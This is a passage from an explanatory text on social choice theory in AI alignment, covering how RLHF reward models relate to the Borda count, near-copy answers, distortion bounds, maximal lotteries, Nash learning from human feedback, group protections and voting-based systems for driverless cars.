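Differentiate the loss with respect to r(*y*). Each rival *z* contributes σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)) − p(*y*, *z*), which is the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum these differences add up to zero, so

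Σ p(*y*, *z*) = Σ σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)), with both sums over all rivals *z* of *y*.

The left side is the Borda score of *y* divided by the number of raters. Adding one half to each side, which counts a tie between *y* and itself, turns the right side into f(r(*y*)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(*z*)) over all answers *z*, including *y*. Because f is the same function for every answer and increases with t, one answer has a higher learned score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

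In the example, A has 120 Borda points, B has 140 and C has 40. Sixty raters put A one place above B, which gives A a 60-point advantage. The other forty put B two places above A, with C between them, which gives B an 80-point advantage, so B finishes 20 points ahead.

If some answer won all its comparisons, its score would grow without limit, so developers often add a penalty on large scores. The ranking still follows the Borda count. The assumption of equal comparisons matters more. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that when the developer draws answers for comparison from some distribution, each answer's win rate is an average weighted by that distribution. If C appeared less than half as often as either A or B, A would win again. Choosing which answers to show the raters is therefore part of the voting rule.

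The same survey traces the matching of averages to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but they all assumed that the statistical model had generated the win rates. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) then restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* and credited Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014.

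Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's pick but that the reward model does not receive as input, most obviously the rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students on low incomes, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains a little, while the students who needed the grant lose a great deal, and the picks don't measure how much anyone cared. The worst-case welfare loss from such missing information is known as distortion. Hidden context also means that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

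The hidden context can also be the criterion raters were asked to apply. A dataset that Anthropic published in 2022 contains one set of comparisons judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets combines the two criteria by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a variant on this data that learns a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. The spread was wide where the two criteria conflicted. Marking down answers with a wide spread made the model much less likely to prefer the output of "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into harmful replies. This is some evidence that the conflict exists in real training data and has practical effects.

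The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. A developer may want this from a chatbot with millions of users, though critics say that it rewards blandness. The more serious complaint is that designers can end up using the rule while meaning to stay neutral, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes.

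The last stage of training, which usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, can also magnify a small lead in reward. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model might give B about 1.4 times as often as A with β = 1, and about 21 times as often with β = 10, even though most of the raters prefer A.

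### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers simplify the raters' picks before training on them. If several raters compare the same two answers, the developer records only the majority's choice and discards the rest as noise. In the example, the data then record only that A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C. The proof above still applies, with every p(*y*, *z*) now equal to 1 or 0, so an answer's score depends on how many majority contests it wins. Voting theorists call this Copeland's rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A returns to first place.

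A step that looks like data cleaning has changed the winner. It also discards the margins, so a majority of 51 to 49 counts as much as a unanimous one. Adding a copy of an answer can still change the ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that each answer wins one contest. If a slightly worse copy of C is added, it loses to both B and C but beats A, which leaves B and C with two wins each and A with one.

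### Near-copies

If the language model had produced a slightly worse copy of A instead of one of B, A would have won by 0.8 to 0.4. The result depended on which answer happened to get a copy. Voting theorists call such copies clones. Since a 1987 paper by Nicolaus Tideman, they have held that adding clones should not change a voting rule's outcome, a test the Borda count fails.

In elections, somebody has to recruit the extra candidates, but a language model produces them constantly because its likely answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few basic ideas. One idea may appear many times with different wording, order or length. The number of versions in the data depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers, and is weak evidence of what people prefer. Exact duplicates are easy to merge, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

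In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward training is sensitive to near-copies of answers and propose a fix. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the chance that it is the nearest answer in the data to a random point in that space, so two near-copies share the weight that one would have had alone. The developer then multiplies each comparison's part of the loss by the weights of both answers.

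The same hundred raters can show how the repair works, with a different answer, D, in place of C. Sixty rank the answers A, B, D; twenty-five rank them B, A, D; and fifteen rank them B, D, A. A leads B in average win rate by 0.725 to 0.70. If a rewording of D is added that raters cannot tell from the original, they split evenly between the two versions. B then leads by 0.80 to 0.77 because it beats both versions every time. If each version gets half of D's former weight, the averages are the same as with a single D, and A leads again.

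Reweighting does not fix the original example. Procaccia and colleagues assume that preferences change gradually across the space, so raters are almost indifferent between an answer and a near-copy. But in the example everyone preferred B to C, however similar the two texts looked. If B and C share a weight equal to A's, B still leads A by 0.575 to 0.55 (counting each answer's comparison with itself as a tie). One could argue that B deserves some credit, since forty people preferred even a clumsy version of it to A, but that is a judgement about voting rules that reweighting cannot settle.

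The guarantee also depends on the chosen measure of similarity. Procaccia and colleagues suggest the distance between numerical representations of the texts, known as embeddings. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may have similar embeddings but give opposite advice, and the method would then treat one of them as largely redundant. Developers no longer have to find every duplicate, but they have to define what counts as one, and people with different values could disagree about that too.

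In a small test, Procaccia and colleagues collected answers to one prompt and used language models in place of human raters. They then trained neural networks on the data with and without added near-copies of answers. The copies changed the scores significantly more under standard training than under weighted training. With only one prompt and simulated raters, the test is weak evidence of how much near-copies distort a commercial reward model.

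### When everyone agrees and the model does not

So far, every answer has had its own score. A real reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it computes all its scores from one set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model with shared parameters can score answer A below answer B even when every rater prefers A to B. This cannot happen under the Borda count, because A would win the direct contest with B and do at least as well as B against every other answer, which gives A the higher score.

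They study the simplest such model, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features. Training adjusts only the weights. This corresponds to freezing a language model's internal representation of the text and training one final layer on top.

An example with four answers and two features shows what can go wrong. Sixty raters care only about helpfulness and forty only about harmlessness. The raters compare every pair of answers, and the developer fits a weight for each feature by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. The last column gives each answer's score relative to H, which is set to zero.

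| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Order of the 60 | Order of the 40 | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100 | 0 | 1st | 4th | 0.50 |
| F | 10 | 20 | 2nd | 3rd | 0.26 |
| G | 1 | 51 | 3rd | 1st | −0.008 |
| H | 0 | 50 | 4th | 2nd | 0 |

G is better than H on both features, and all hundred raters prefer it to H, yet it gets the lower score. G comes last here, but it would have tied with E for first place if each answer's score could be set independently.

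The other comparisons cause this. E beats F, F beats H and E beats H, each by 60 to 40, so the loss is smallest when the scores rise in fairly even steps from H to F to E. Helpfulness rises very unevenly, from 0 to 10 to 100. Harmlessness falls from 50 to 20 to 0, so a negative weight on it produces steps of about the right size. The fitted weights are roughly 0.0008 for helpfulness and −0.0084 for harmlessness. These weights put G below H, but the two answers are so alike that the mistake barely affects the total loss.

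Ge and colleagues' own construction uses three answers and a near-copy of each. Their theorem covers the usual loss functions, meaning all convex functions that penalise a score gap in the wrong direction, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the published proof but say that the theorem holds with the correct value. Ge and colleagues also show that majority labels do not solve the problem. Any rule that uses only the majority preference between each pair of answers and returns a weighted sum of features must sometimes override a unanimous preference.

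A more flexible reward model does not prevent this failure in general, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. The failure persists when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, even with only two features and three raters. It also persists for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of their parameters. A more flexible model does need a larger counterexample. Their construction for polynomials uses 4 answers at degree 1, 8 at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10.

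Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure by comparing it to a limited budget. When raters disagree about a pair of answers, training penalizes a large score gap in either direction because it contradicts some raters. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights small. Comparisons that occur often, or that involve very different answers, have the most influence on how training uses those small weights, while a unanimous preference between two similar answers has little. With an explicit cap on the weights, the same failure can occur even with one perfectly consistent rater.

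Their explanation also suggests a remedy. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly across all directions of the feature space and the two options are the same distance apart in every comparison. Real data do not look like this, but a developer could bring them closer by choosing or reweighting comparisons. Even if the data met these conditions, the model could still contradict the ranking that majorities support on every pair.

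### How far this applies to models in use

These theorems show that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Developers often train the features together with the final layer, which gives a reward model more freedom than the theorems allow. Hundreds of raters also rarely all agree on a pair. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this and argue that their result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One answer can easily beat another on all three, and a developer would certainly want the better answer to score higher.

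Nasipuri and colleagues measured the failure on human rankings. They used 2,710 votes from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements on which a divided group might agree. In each vote, five people ranked four statements. For each trial, the researchers sampled 500 votes, used a general-purpose text encoder to convert each statement and its question into 768 features, and fitted a linear reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model reversed the majority's preference on 2.24 per cent of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and on 22.71 per cent of the other pairs with a majority preference.

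They also fitted a second linear model, penalising it for each unanimous or majority preference it got wrong. It reversed only 0.44 per cent of the unanimous preferences and 1.72 per cent of the majority ones. The features could therefore accommodate nearly all of these preferences, and most of the first model's reversals came from its loss function. Some of the majority reversals would probably have occurred even with free scores, since the Borda count sometimes contradicts majorities, as it did with A and B. The researchers tested both models on the same rankings they had used to fit them, so the figures do not show how well either would do on new statements.

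A linear model on ready-made features also differs greatly from a commercial reward model, which may have billions of parameters but must handle a far wider range of prompts. The rate of reversals in a commercial model could therefore be higher or lower than 2 per cent. A developer could measure it by having several raters judge the same pairs and counting how often the model contradicts all of them.

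## Aggregation rules proposed for training, and what they guarantee

A reward model could match the majority's preference in every comparison and still lead a chatbot to give answers that leave people worse off on average. Raters' choices do not record how much they care, which limits how much welfare a developer can guarantee, though some aggregation rules guarantee more than others.

### What a pick leaves out

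Suppose a developer is considering replacing a chatbot's usual answer to a question with a new one. The new answer is better by 3 units of utility for 34 per cent of people and worse by 1 unit for the other 66 per cent, so the change would raise average welfare by 0.36 units (0.34 × 3 − 0.66 × 1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the people who gain pick the new answer 95 per cent of the time and the people who lose pick it 27 per cent of the time, so it wins 50.1 per cent of all comparisons. If everyone were indifferent between the two answers, the new one would win 50 per cent of comparisons and the change would not affect welfare. If 33.8 per cent of people gained and the rest lost, the new answer would also win 50 per cent, but the change would raise average welfare by 0.35 units.

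This happens because the function σ flattens out for large differences. A gain of 3 raises someone's chance of picking the new answer from one half by 45 percentage points, while a loss of 1 lowers it by 23. A person with three times as much at stake therefore has only about twice the influence. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that populations with different average welfare can produce the same win rates unless the chance of picking an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility. The developer could not tell two such populations apart by collecting more data of the same kind.

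### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much welfare this can lose. In their model, each person *i* has a utility u_i(*y*) between 0 and 1 for every answer *y*, and picks *y* over *z* with probability σ(η(u_i(*y*) − u_i(*z*))), where η measures how sharply people respond to differences in utility. Someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time at η = 1, and 1 per cent of the time at η = 4.6.

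Let W(*y*) be the average utility of answer *y* across the population, and let W(*f*) be the average utility that a rule *f* achieves with unlimited picks. The distortion of the rule is then

dist(*f*) = the largest possible value of (max W(*y*)) / W(*f*), over all populations.

A distortion of 1 means the rule always finds the best answer, while a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the average utility they could have had.

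If each person supplies one pick and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Gölz and colleagues prove this by constructing a population whose picks conceal the best answer. Here is a version with η = 4.6. About 38 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The other 62 per cent value A at 0 and all the others at 0.3. The minority picks A 99 per cent of the time and the majority picks it 20 per cent of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. Any two of the other answers also tie. Nothing in the data distinguishes A, and with many answers a rule will almost certainly miss it. A has an average utility of 0.38 and the others have 0.19, a ratio of 2.0.

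The ratio approaches its limit of 2.34 as the majority's 0.3 shrinks towards zero and the minority shrinks with it. Near that limit, even A is worth almost nothing on average, so distortion can be high even when all the answers are poor. In the version above, however, the loss is a substantial 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These bounds are much better than earlier ones in voting theory. If people always pick the answer they prefer, however slightly, the distortion of even randomised rules grows at least with the square root of the number of answers, and the Borda count has no finite bound. If people who barely care pick almost at random, their choices also carry information about how strong their preferences are. Another way to limit distortion is to assume that utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), the bounds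 then depend on the number of features instead of the number of answers, so adding duplicate answers does not make them worse.

### Maximal lotteries

One known rule achieves D(η) exactly. It returns a lottery over answers, called a maximal lottery, which can be understood through a game between two players. Each player secretly names an answer, possibly at random. A randomly chosen person then picks one of the two answers, and the player who named it wins. A maximal lottery is a way of randomising that no opponent can beat on average. Such a lottery always exists because the game treats both players alike.

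Take a hundred people with these rankings:

- thirty rank A, then B, then C
- thirty-five rank B, then C, then A
- thirty rank C, then A, then B
- five rank C, then B, then A

A beats B with 60 per cent, B beats C with 65 per cent, and C beats A with 70 per cent, so the winning margins are 20, 30 and 40 percentage points. A player who always names the same answer can be beaten. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with 4/9 and C with 2/9. Against an opponent who always names A, it loses by 20 points when it draws B and wins by 40 when it draws C. These cancel on average, because (4/9) × 20 equals (2/9) × 40. The lottery also breaks even on average against B and against C, and so against any mixture of the three.

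When three answers beat one another in a cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the largest victory, over A, but gets the smallest probability. If C beat A by more, A would be riskier to name and B's probability would rise, because B beats C.

The Borda count ties B and C in this example. If C beat A with 71 per cent, C would win, and with 69 per cent B would. A model trained hard towards the highest score would always answer C in the first case and always answer B in the second. The maximal lottery changes little, giving B a probability of 46 per cent in the first case and 43 per cent in the second.

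The welfare guarantee has a short proof. For any utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1,

σ(η(*u* − *v*)) − 1/2 ≤ η(*u*/4 − ℓ*v*), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

Let *u* be a person's utility from the answer the lottery draws and *v* her utility from the answer with the highest average utility. A maximal lottery at least ties with every answer, including the best one, so the left side cannot be negative when averaged over everyone. The average of the right side cannot be negative either, so the lottery's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best possible. D(η) equals 1/(4ℓ).

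The proof for the Borda count must apply this inequality twice, because a Borda winner does well against the average rival but may lose directly to the best answer. This gives an upper bound of D(η)² on the Borda count's distortion. Gölz and colleagues also show that this distortion is at least about η when η is large, which is roughly twice the distortion of maximal lotteries. Its exact growth rate, between η and η², is unknown.

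| η | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If raters are somewhat inconsistent, the choice between the two rules matters little for average welfare. It matters more when they are decisive.

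Maximal lotteries resolve cycles by randomising, but they do not protect minorities. When an answer is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it, so a group of 51 per cent with identical preferences gets its favourite every time. Adding exact copies of an answer only divides that answer's probability among them, but adding near-copies can change the lottery a great deal. If A and B tie, for example, a near-copy of B that is very slightly better beats both and is always selected.

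### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can produce too many answers for anyone to list every contest between them. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed training the model to play the game instead.

The developer first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. The model does not score answers individually, so it can represent a cycle. With enough data, its prediction for a pair, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, does not depend on which other answers the developer collected.

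The language model then writes an answer to each prompt, and an opponent writes another. The preference model estimates how likely the first answer is to be preferred, and training uses that estimate as the reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Without the penalty, and for a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, the equilibrium strategy is the maximal lottery.

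A model that trains only against its latest version may cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Many game-solving methods avoid this by averaging over all past versions, but storing and running so many copies of a large language model would take a lot of memory and computation. Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the model trains against a blend of its current and original versions. They prove that the current model itself then approaches the equilibrium of the game with the drift penalty. The proof covers a simplified case in which training can adjust the probability of each answer directly.

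They tested the method on summarising texts, with eight different blends. A larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the summaries with those of a model trained by ordinary RLHF.

| Weight of the original model in the opponent | Share of comparisons won against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 (only the current model) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
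| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (only the original model) | 14.8% |

An opponent that stays too close to the original model is too easy to beat. The model trained only against the original beat it 94 per cent of the time but lost heavily to the RLHF model.

The 59.8 per cent is the best result from several settings, and Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that either approach is superior. They had not tuned each method carefully, and the two approaches rely on different learned models whose quality may differ. The experiment shows that the method can work at the scale of a language model, but because one language model did all the judging, it does not test whether the method handles human disagreement better.

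### When the training data do not match the model

The drift penalty complicates the comparison with RLHF. Suppose again that η = 4.6. Five per cent of people value answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0. The remaining 95 per cent value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. The average value of A is 0.19 and that of B is 0.05, and people choosing between the two would pick A 68 per cent of the time.

A and B both almost always lose to C, but B wins 5.9 per cent of its contests with C and A only 4.8 per cent, because B's few supporters reliably choose it. If C appears in the comparisons a hundred times as often as either A or B, these contests determine the scores, and B scores higher than A. This does harm if the original model almost never gives C and the limit on drift stops training from changing that, because the real choice is then between A and B. RLHF moves the chatbot towards B, and people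 get about a quarter of the welfare that A would have given them.

Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. The distortion is unbounded if the developer pairs some answers unusually often. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of D(η) in every case, because its opponent faces the same limit on drift and would exploit the choice of B by playing A.

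The same concern applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to these choices and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. The top-ranked model may therefore not be the most useful on average.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favourable to RLHF. They study a version that clips extreme rewards, and they trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the answers the original model tends to give. In a representative case, the distortion is roughly proportional to η times the size of this mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. Without a mismatch, the distortion is of order η, which no rule can improve on by more than a constant factor. They conclude that diverse preferences alone do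 not usually make RLHF break down.

Both results can be true, because one concerns the worst possible data and the other limits how bad the data are. A developer who already uses RLHF may find it easier to collect comparisons between answers generated by the original model than to change the voting rule. Neither change helps a group that becomes worse off while the average rises.

### Protecting particular groups

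A direct way to protect such a group is to maximize the welfare of the worst-off group. Gölz and colleagues describe methods that sort raters into clusters, learn a reward model for each, and train the chatbot to maximize the lowest expected reward among the clusters. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024.

The max-min objective can greatly reduce utility for people outside the worst-off group. Suppose one answer gives 90 per cent of people a utility of 0.9 and the rest 0.2, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.3 respectively. The objective chooses the second, which raises the minority's utility by 0.1 and lowers the majority's by 0.5. People will disagree about whether that is right. Bradley–Terry scores also have no natural zero, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model could change which group appears worst off. The developer therefore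 has to put the groups on a common scale, which can't be determined from the picks alone.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead compare each group's outcome with the best that a single lottery could do for that group. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, uses the fact that a chatbot with user accounts can give different people different answers. Given enough data, the method achieves a distortion of at most D(η) for every group on a list at the same time. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the limit on drift allows the chatbot to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

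Training separately for each group is simple when nobody belongs to more than one. When groups overlap, treating each combination of memberships separately can be impractical, because 20 groups can produce more than a million combinations. The algorithm of Brodkey and colleagues instead keeps one lottery and one weight per group. When a user arrives, it blends the lotteries of all her groups, then uses her single pick to update them all. The data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but guarantees for smaller groups require more users, about ten times as many for a group with 1 per cent of users as for one with 10 per cent.

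They tested the method on two sets of ratings. In each, they generated one pick per person and used the ratings to measure welfare. The first set came from 3,369 people who had tasted four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and expertise. For the second, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The table gives the average distortion for whichever group fared worst.

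| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, Nash learning raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group would have done better with a coffee chosen at random. Choosing at random worked badly for the sky question, partly because two of the six answers were false.

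The main experiments used picks without noise, for which D(η) is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. Even so, no trained method's worst-group distortion averaged more than 1.36. This fits An and Du's remark that universal guarantees can be too pessimistic about realistic data, though they add that such guarantees can also be too optimistic once conditions change or people behave strategically. Brodkey and colleagues call their studies exploratory, and they chose the coffee groups after seeing some of the data. The coffee data also cover only four options, far fewer than the responses a chatbot could give.

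A chatbot can explain the sky differently to a child and a physicist, but a system that sets a speed limit or a hospital budget cannot set a different one for each group. Its developer still needs a rule that produces one result for everyone.

### Asking each person for more

The limit of D(η) applies when each person makes one comparison. A developer could instead ask each person for two and record that they came from the same person.

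In the earlier example, the new answer benefits 34 per cent of people by 3 units and harms the rest by 1. If every rater compares it with the old answer twice, and chance affects each pick separately, about 36 per cent choose the new answer both times, 35 per cent reject it both times, and 29 per cent switch. If everyone were indifferent, half would switch. A second pick from each rater therefore reveals disagreement that the first pick alone could not.

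It does not show which side cares more. If 66 per cent gained 1 unit and 34 per cent lost 3, the figures would be almost the same, but average welfare would fall by 0.36 instead of rising. To estimate how much each side cares, the developer needs assumptions that connect a person's choices on different questions. For example, it could assume that each person gives fixed weights to a few features of an answer, such as brevity or caution, so that her choice on one pair helps predict her choice on another.

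*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes two studies of models like this, one by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Luise Ge and colleagues. Both find that one comparison per person is not enough to pursue more egalitarian goals. Under mild conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of types of people, and a developer can then pursue any welfare goal. One such goal is to maximise Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. If one answer gives two people 2 units each and another gives them 3 and 1, the totals are equal, but Nash welfare is 4 for the even split and 3 for the uneven one.

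The survey also mentions asking raters for the best of three answers, which makes preferences almost fully identifiable under suitable conditions. Another study in the survey uses the time people take to choose, which can indicate how strongly they feel. Either method would cost less than a new rating system, though raters could also answer slowly because they are tired or the texts are long.

Collecting more comparisons from each person helps only if the rule makes use of them. Gölz and colleagues show that for any rule that gives a Condorcet loser no more than an equal share of the probability, D(η) remains a lower bound however many comparisons each person makes. The Borda count and maximal lotteries are both such rules. In their construction, a small group values one answer so highly that it has the highest average welfare, even though it narrowly loses to every other answer. A developer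 who wants to maximise welfare must therefore sometimes choose an answer that loses every majority contest, which may be hard to defend to a public that expects something like a vote.

### Several reward models instead of one

Every method described so far produces a single collective objective, or one per group. In 2025, Daniel Halpern and three colleagues proposed preserving the disagreement among raters by learning a small set of reward models, each with a weight. Each model ranks the answers consistently, and the developer chooses the rankings and weights so that, for each pair of answers, the weighted share of models preferring one answer matches the share of picks it received. Unlike clustering, this does not require sorting raters into groups first.

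For the hundred people in the cycle above, four reward models, one for each ranking, with weights of 30, 35, 30 and 5 per cent, reproduce all three contests exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* lists several ways to use such a set. A chatbot could show several answers side by side, write a statement that reconciles them, follow the model closest to the user's stated preferences, or choose a model at random each time. In this example, random choice would give A 30 per cent of the time and B and C 35 per cent each. If 60 people favoured A and 40 favoured B, random choice would give B 40 per cent of the time, while a maximal lottery would never give B.

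However, the pairwise shares do not determine the set. Weights of 25 per cent on A > B > C, 40 per cent on B > C > A, 30 per cent on C > A > B and 5 per cent on A > C > B give the same shares in all three contests. Under random choice, B would now appear 40 per cent of the time and C 30 per cent. Win rates alone would therefore not support a developer's claim to represent people in proportion to their numbers. Proportional sampling also gives bad views their share, so it suits disputes over values better than disputes over facts.

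### Mishra's impossibility argument

Abhilash Mishra argued in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) that no method of this kind can align an AI system with everyone. Part of his argument is that, because of Arrow's theorem, a developer who trains on human feedback has no uniquely correct way to combine it and has to choose which of Arrow's conditions to violate.

The second part uses a theorem about letting people decide their own private affairs, which the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Suppose a chatbot can tell crude jokes to Ruth, to Tom or to neither. Ruth would most like it to tell none, but would rather hear the jokes herself than let Tom enjoy them. Tom would most like Ruth to hear them, then himself, and likes the option of no jokes least. If each of them decides what they hear, no jokes beats jokes for Ruth, and jokes for Tom beats no jokes. But both prefer jokes for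 Ruth to jokes for Tom, so every option loses to another. Respecting unanimous preferences can therefore conflict with letting people decide their private affairs, and Mishra concludes that a system aligned with everyone's values must override some individual's private ethical preferences.

The methods above do not refute either theorem. Each gives up something that the theorems assume.

| Method | What it gives up |
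|---|---|
| Ordinary reward training | Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two answers can depend on a third |
| Maximal lotteries and Nash learning | A collective ranking: the result is a lottery, and majorities may still form a cycle |
| Two comparisons per person | Arrow's restriction to rankings, and his demand that the rule work for every possible set of preferences |
| Max-min training | Arrow's restriction to rankings: it compares levels of welfare between groups |
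| Groupwise learning | One result for everyone |
| A set of reward models | A single collective preference |

Mishra recommends that governments require developers to disclose their voting rules, and that developers align systems narrowly with particular groups of users. The first recommendation follows from his argument, since people can only object to the violated condition if they know which one it is. The case for the second is weaker, because Arrow's theorem still applies within a group if its members' preferences can differ enough. Narrow alignment also leaves Ruth and Tom's problem unsolved, because each of them cares about what the chatbot tells the other. A developer could settle it by ignoring preferences about other people's conversations, but would then have to decide which preferences are about other people.

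## Predicting each person's vote and holding an election on every decision

Most of the methods so far combine people's judgements once, while the developer is training the system. Another approach, which Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, is to hold an election on every decision using predicted votes. The designer asks each participant to compare pairs of options in example cases, then fits a separate model to each participant's answers. When a new case arises, the system uses the models to predict how each participant would rank the options, and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

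Predicting each person's vote allows elections on decisions that are too frequent or urgent for real ballots. It also means people no longer cast the votes themselves.

### Driverless cars

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for a driverless car whose brakes have failed. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors two possible outcomes of a crash and asks which one the car should choose. In one case, the victims are either pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a doctor and a cat, or the car's passengers, including a girl and two elderly people. About 1.3 million people made 18.3 million of these comparisons, an average of 14 each.

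The system describes each outcome by 23 numbers. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, how many victims there are, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. Each person's model is a list of 23 weights, β, one per number. The chance that she prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β·(*x* − *z*)).

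Here β·(*x* − *z*) is the difference between the two outcomes' weighted sums, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is shaped much like σ in the Bradley–Terry model. If one outcome's weighted sum is 1 point higher under a person's weights, she chooses it 84 per cent of the time.

A car can't run 1.3 million models in the moment before a crash, so Noothigattu and colleagues average everyone's weights beforehand. The average can favour a different option from the one the individual models favour overall. For example, if 60 people's weights score *x* 1 point higher than *z* and 40 people's weights score it 2 points lower, the individual models together give *x* a 51 per cent chance of being chosen over *z*, but the average weights put *x* behind by 0.2 points. People whose answers are more consistent get larger weights, so they influence the average more.

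With a single list of weights, the election becomes very fast because of a property called swap-dominance. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking that puts *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. If *a* swap-dominates *b*, no voting rule can elect *b* and reject *a* if it treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never hurts an option for moving up the ballots. If such a rule did, exchanging the two names on every ballot would make *a* win and *b* lose. But on balance the exchange only moves *b* up and *a* down, so *b* must still win and *a* must still lose, which is a contradiction.

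Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under their averaged model, the option with the highest weighted sum swap-dominates all the others. That option is therefore a winner under plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule, and the car only has to calculate one sum per outcome. In the chatbot example with a hundred voters, where different rules elected different answers, none of the three answers swap-dominates another. The averaged model can never produce an electorate like that one, because averaging removes the kind of disagreement that leads voting rules to different winners.

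The researchers measured what the averaging loses by comparing the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count among the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The choices matched in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent of cases with ten. These figures do not show how often the car would do what the 1.3 million people wanted, because nobody knows how those people would have voted on the test cases.

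The models of individual voters are probably less reliable than the averaging. In a simulation with 20 voters, 20 features and five options, elections among the fitted models picked the right winner 75 per cent of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and 88 per cent when each had made 100. Moral Machine visitors made 14 on average, fewer than the number of weights in each model. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that this may be too few, and cite later work that improved the predictions by sharing information across the models. They also expect much of the noise from hasty answers to cancel out over so many voters. That should happen with random errors, but averaging will not remove a bias that most visitors share.

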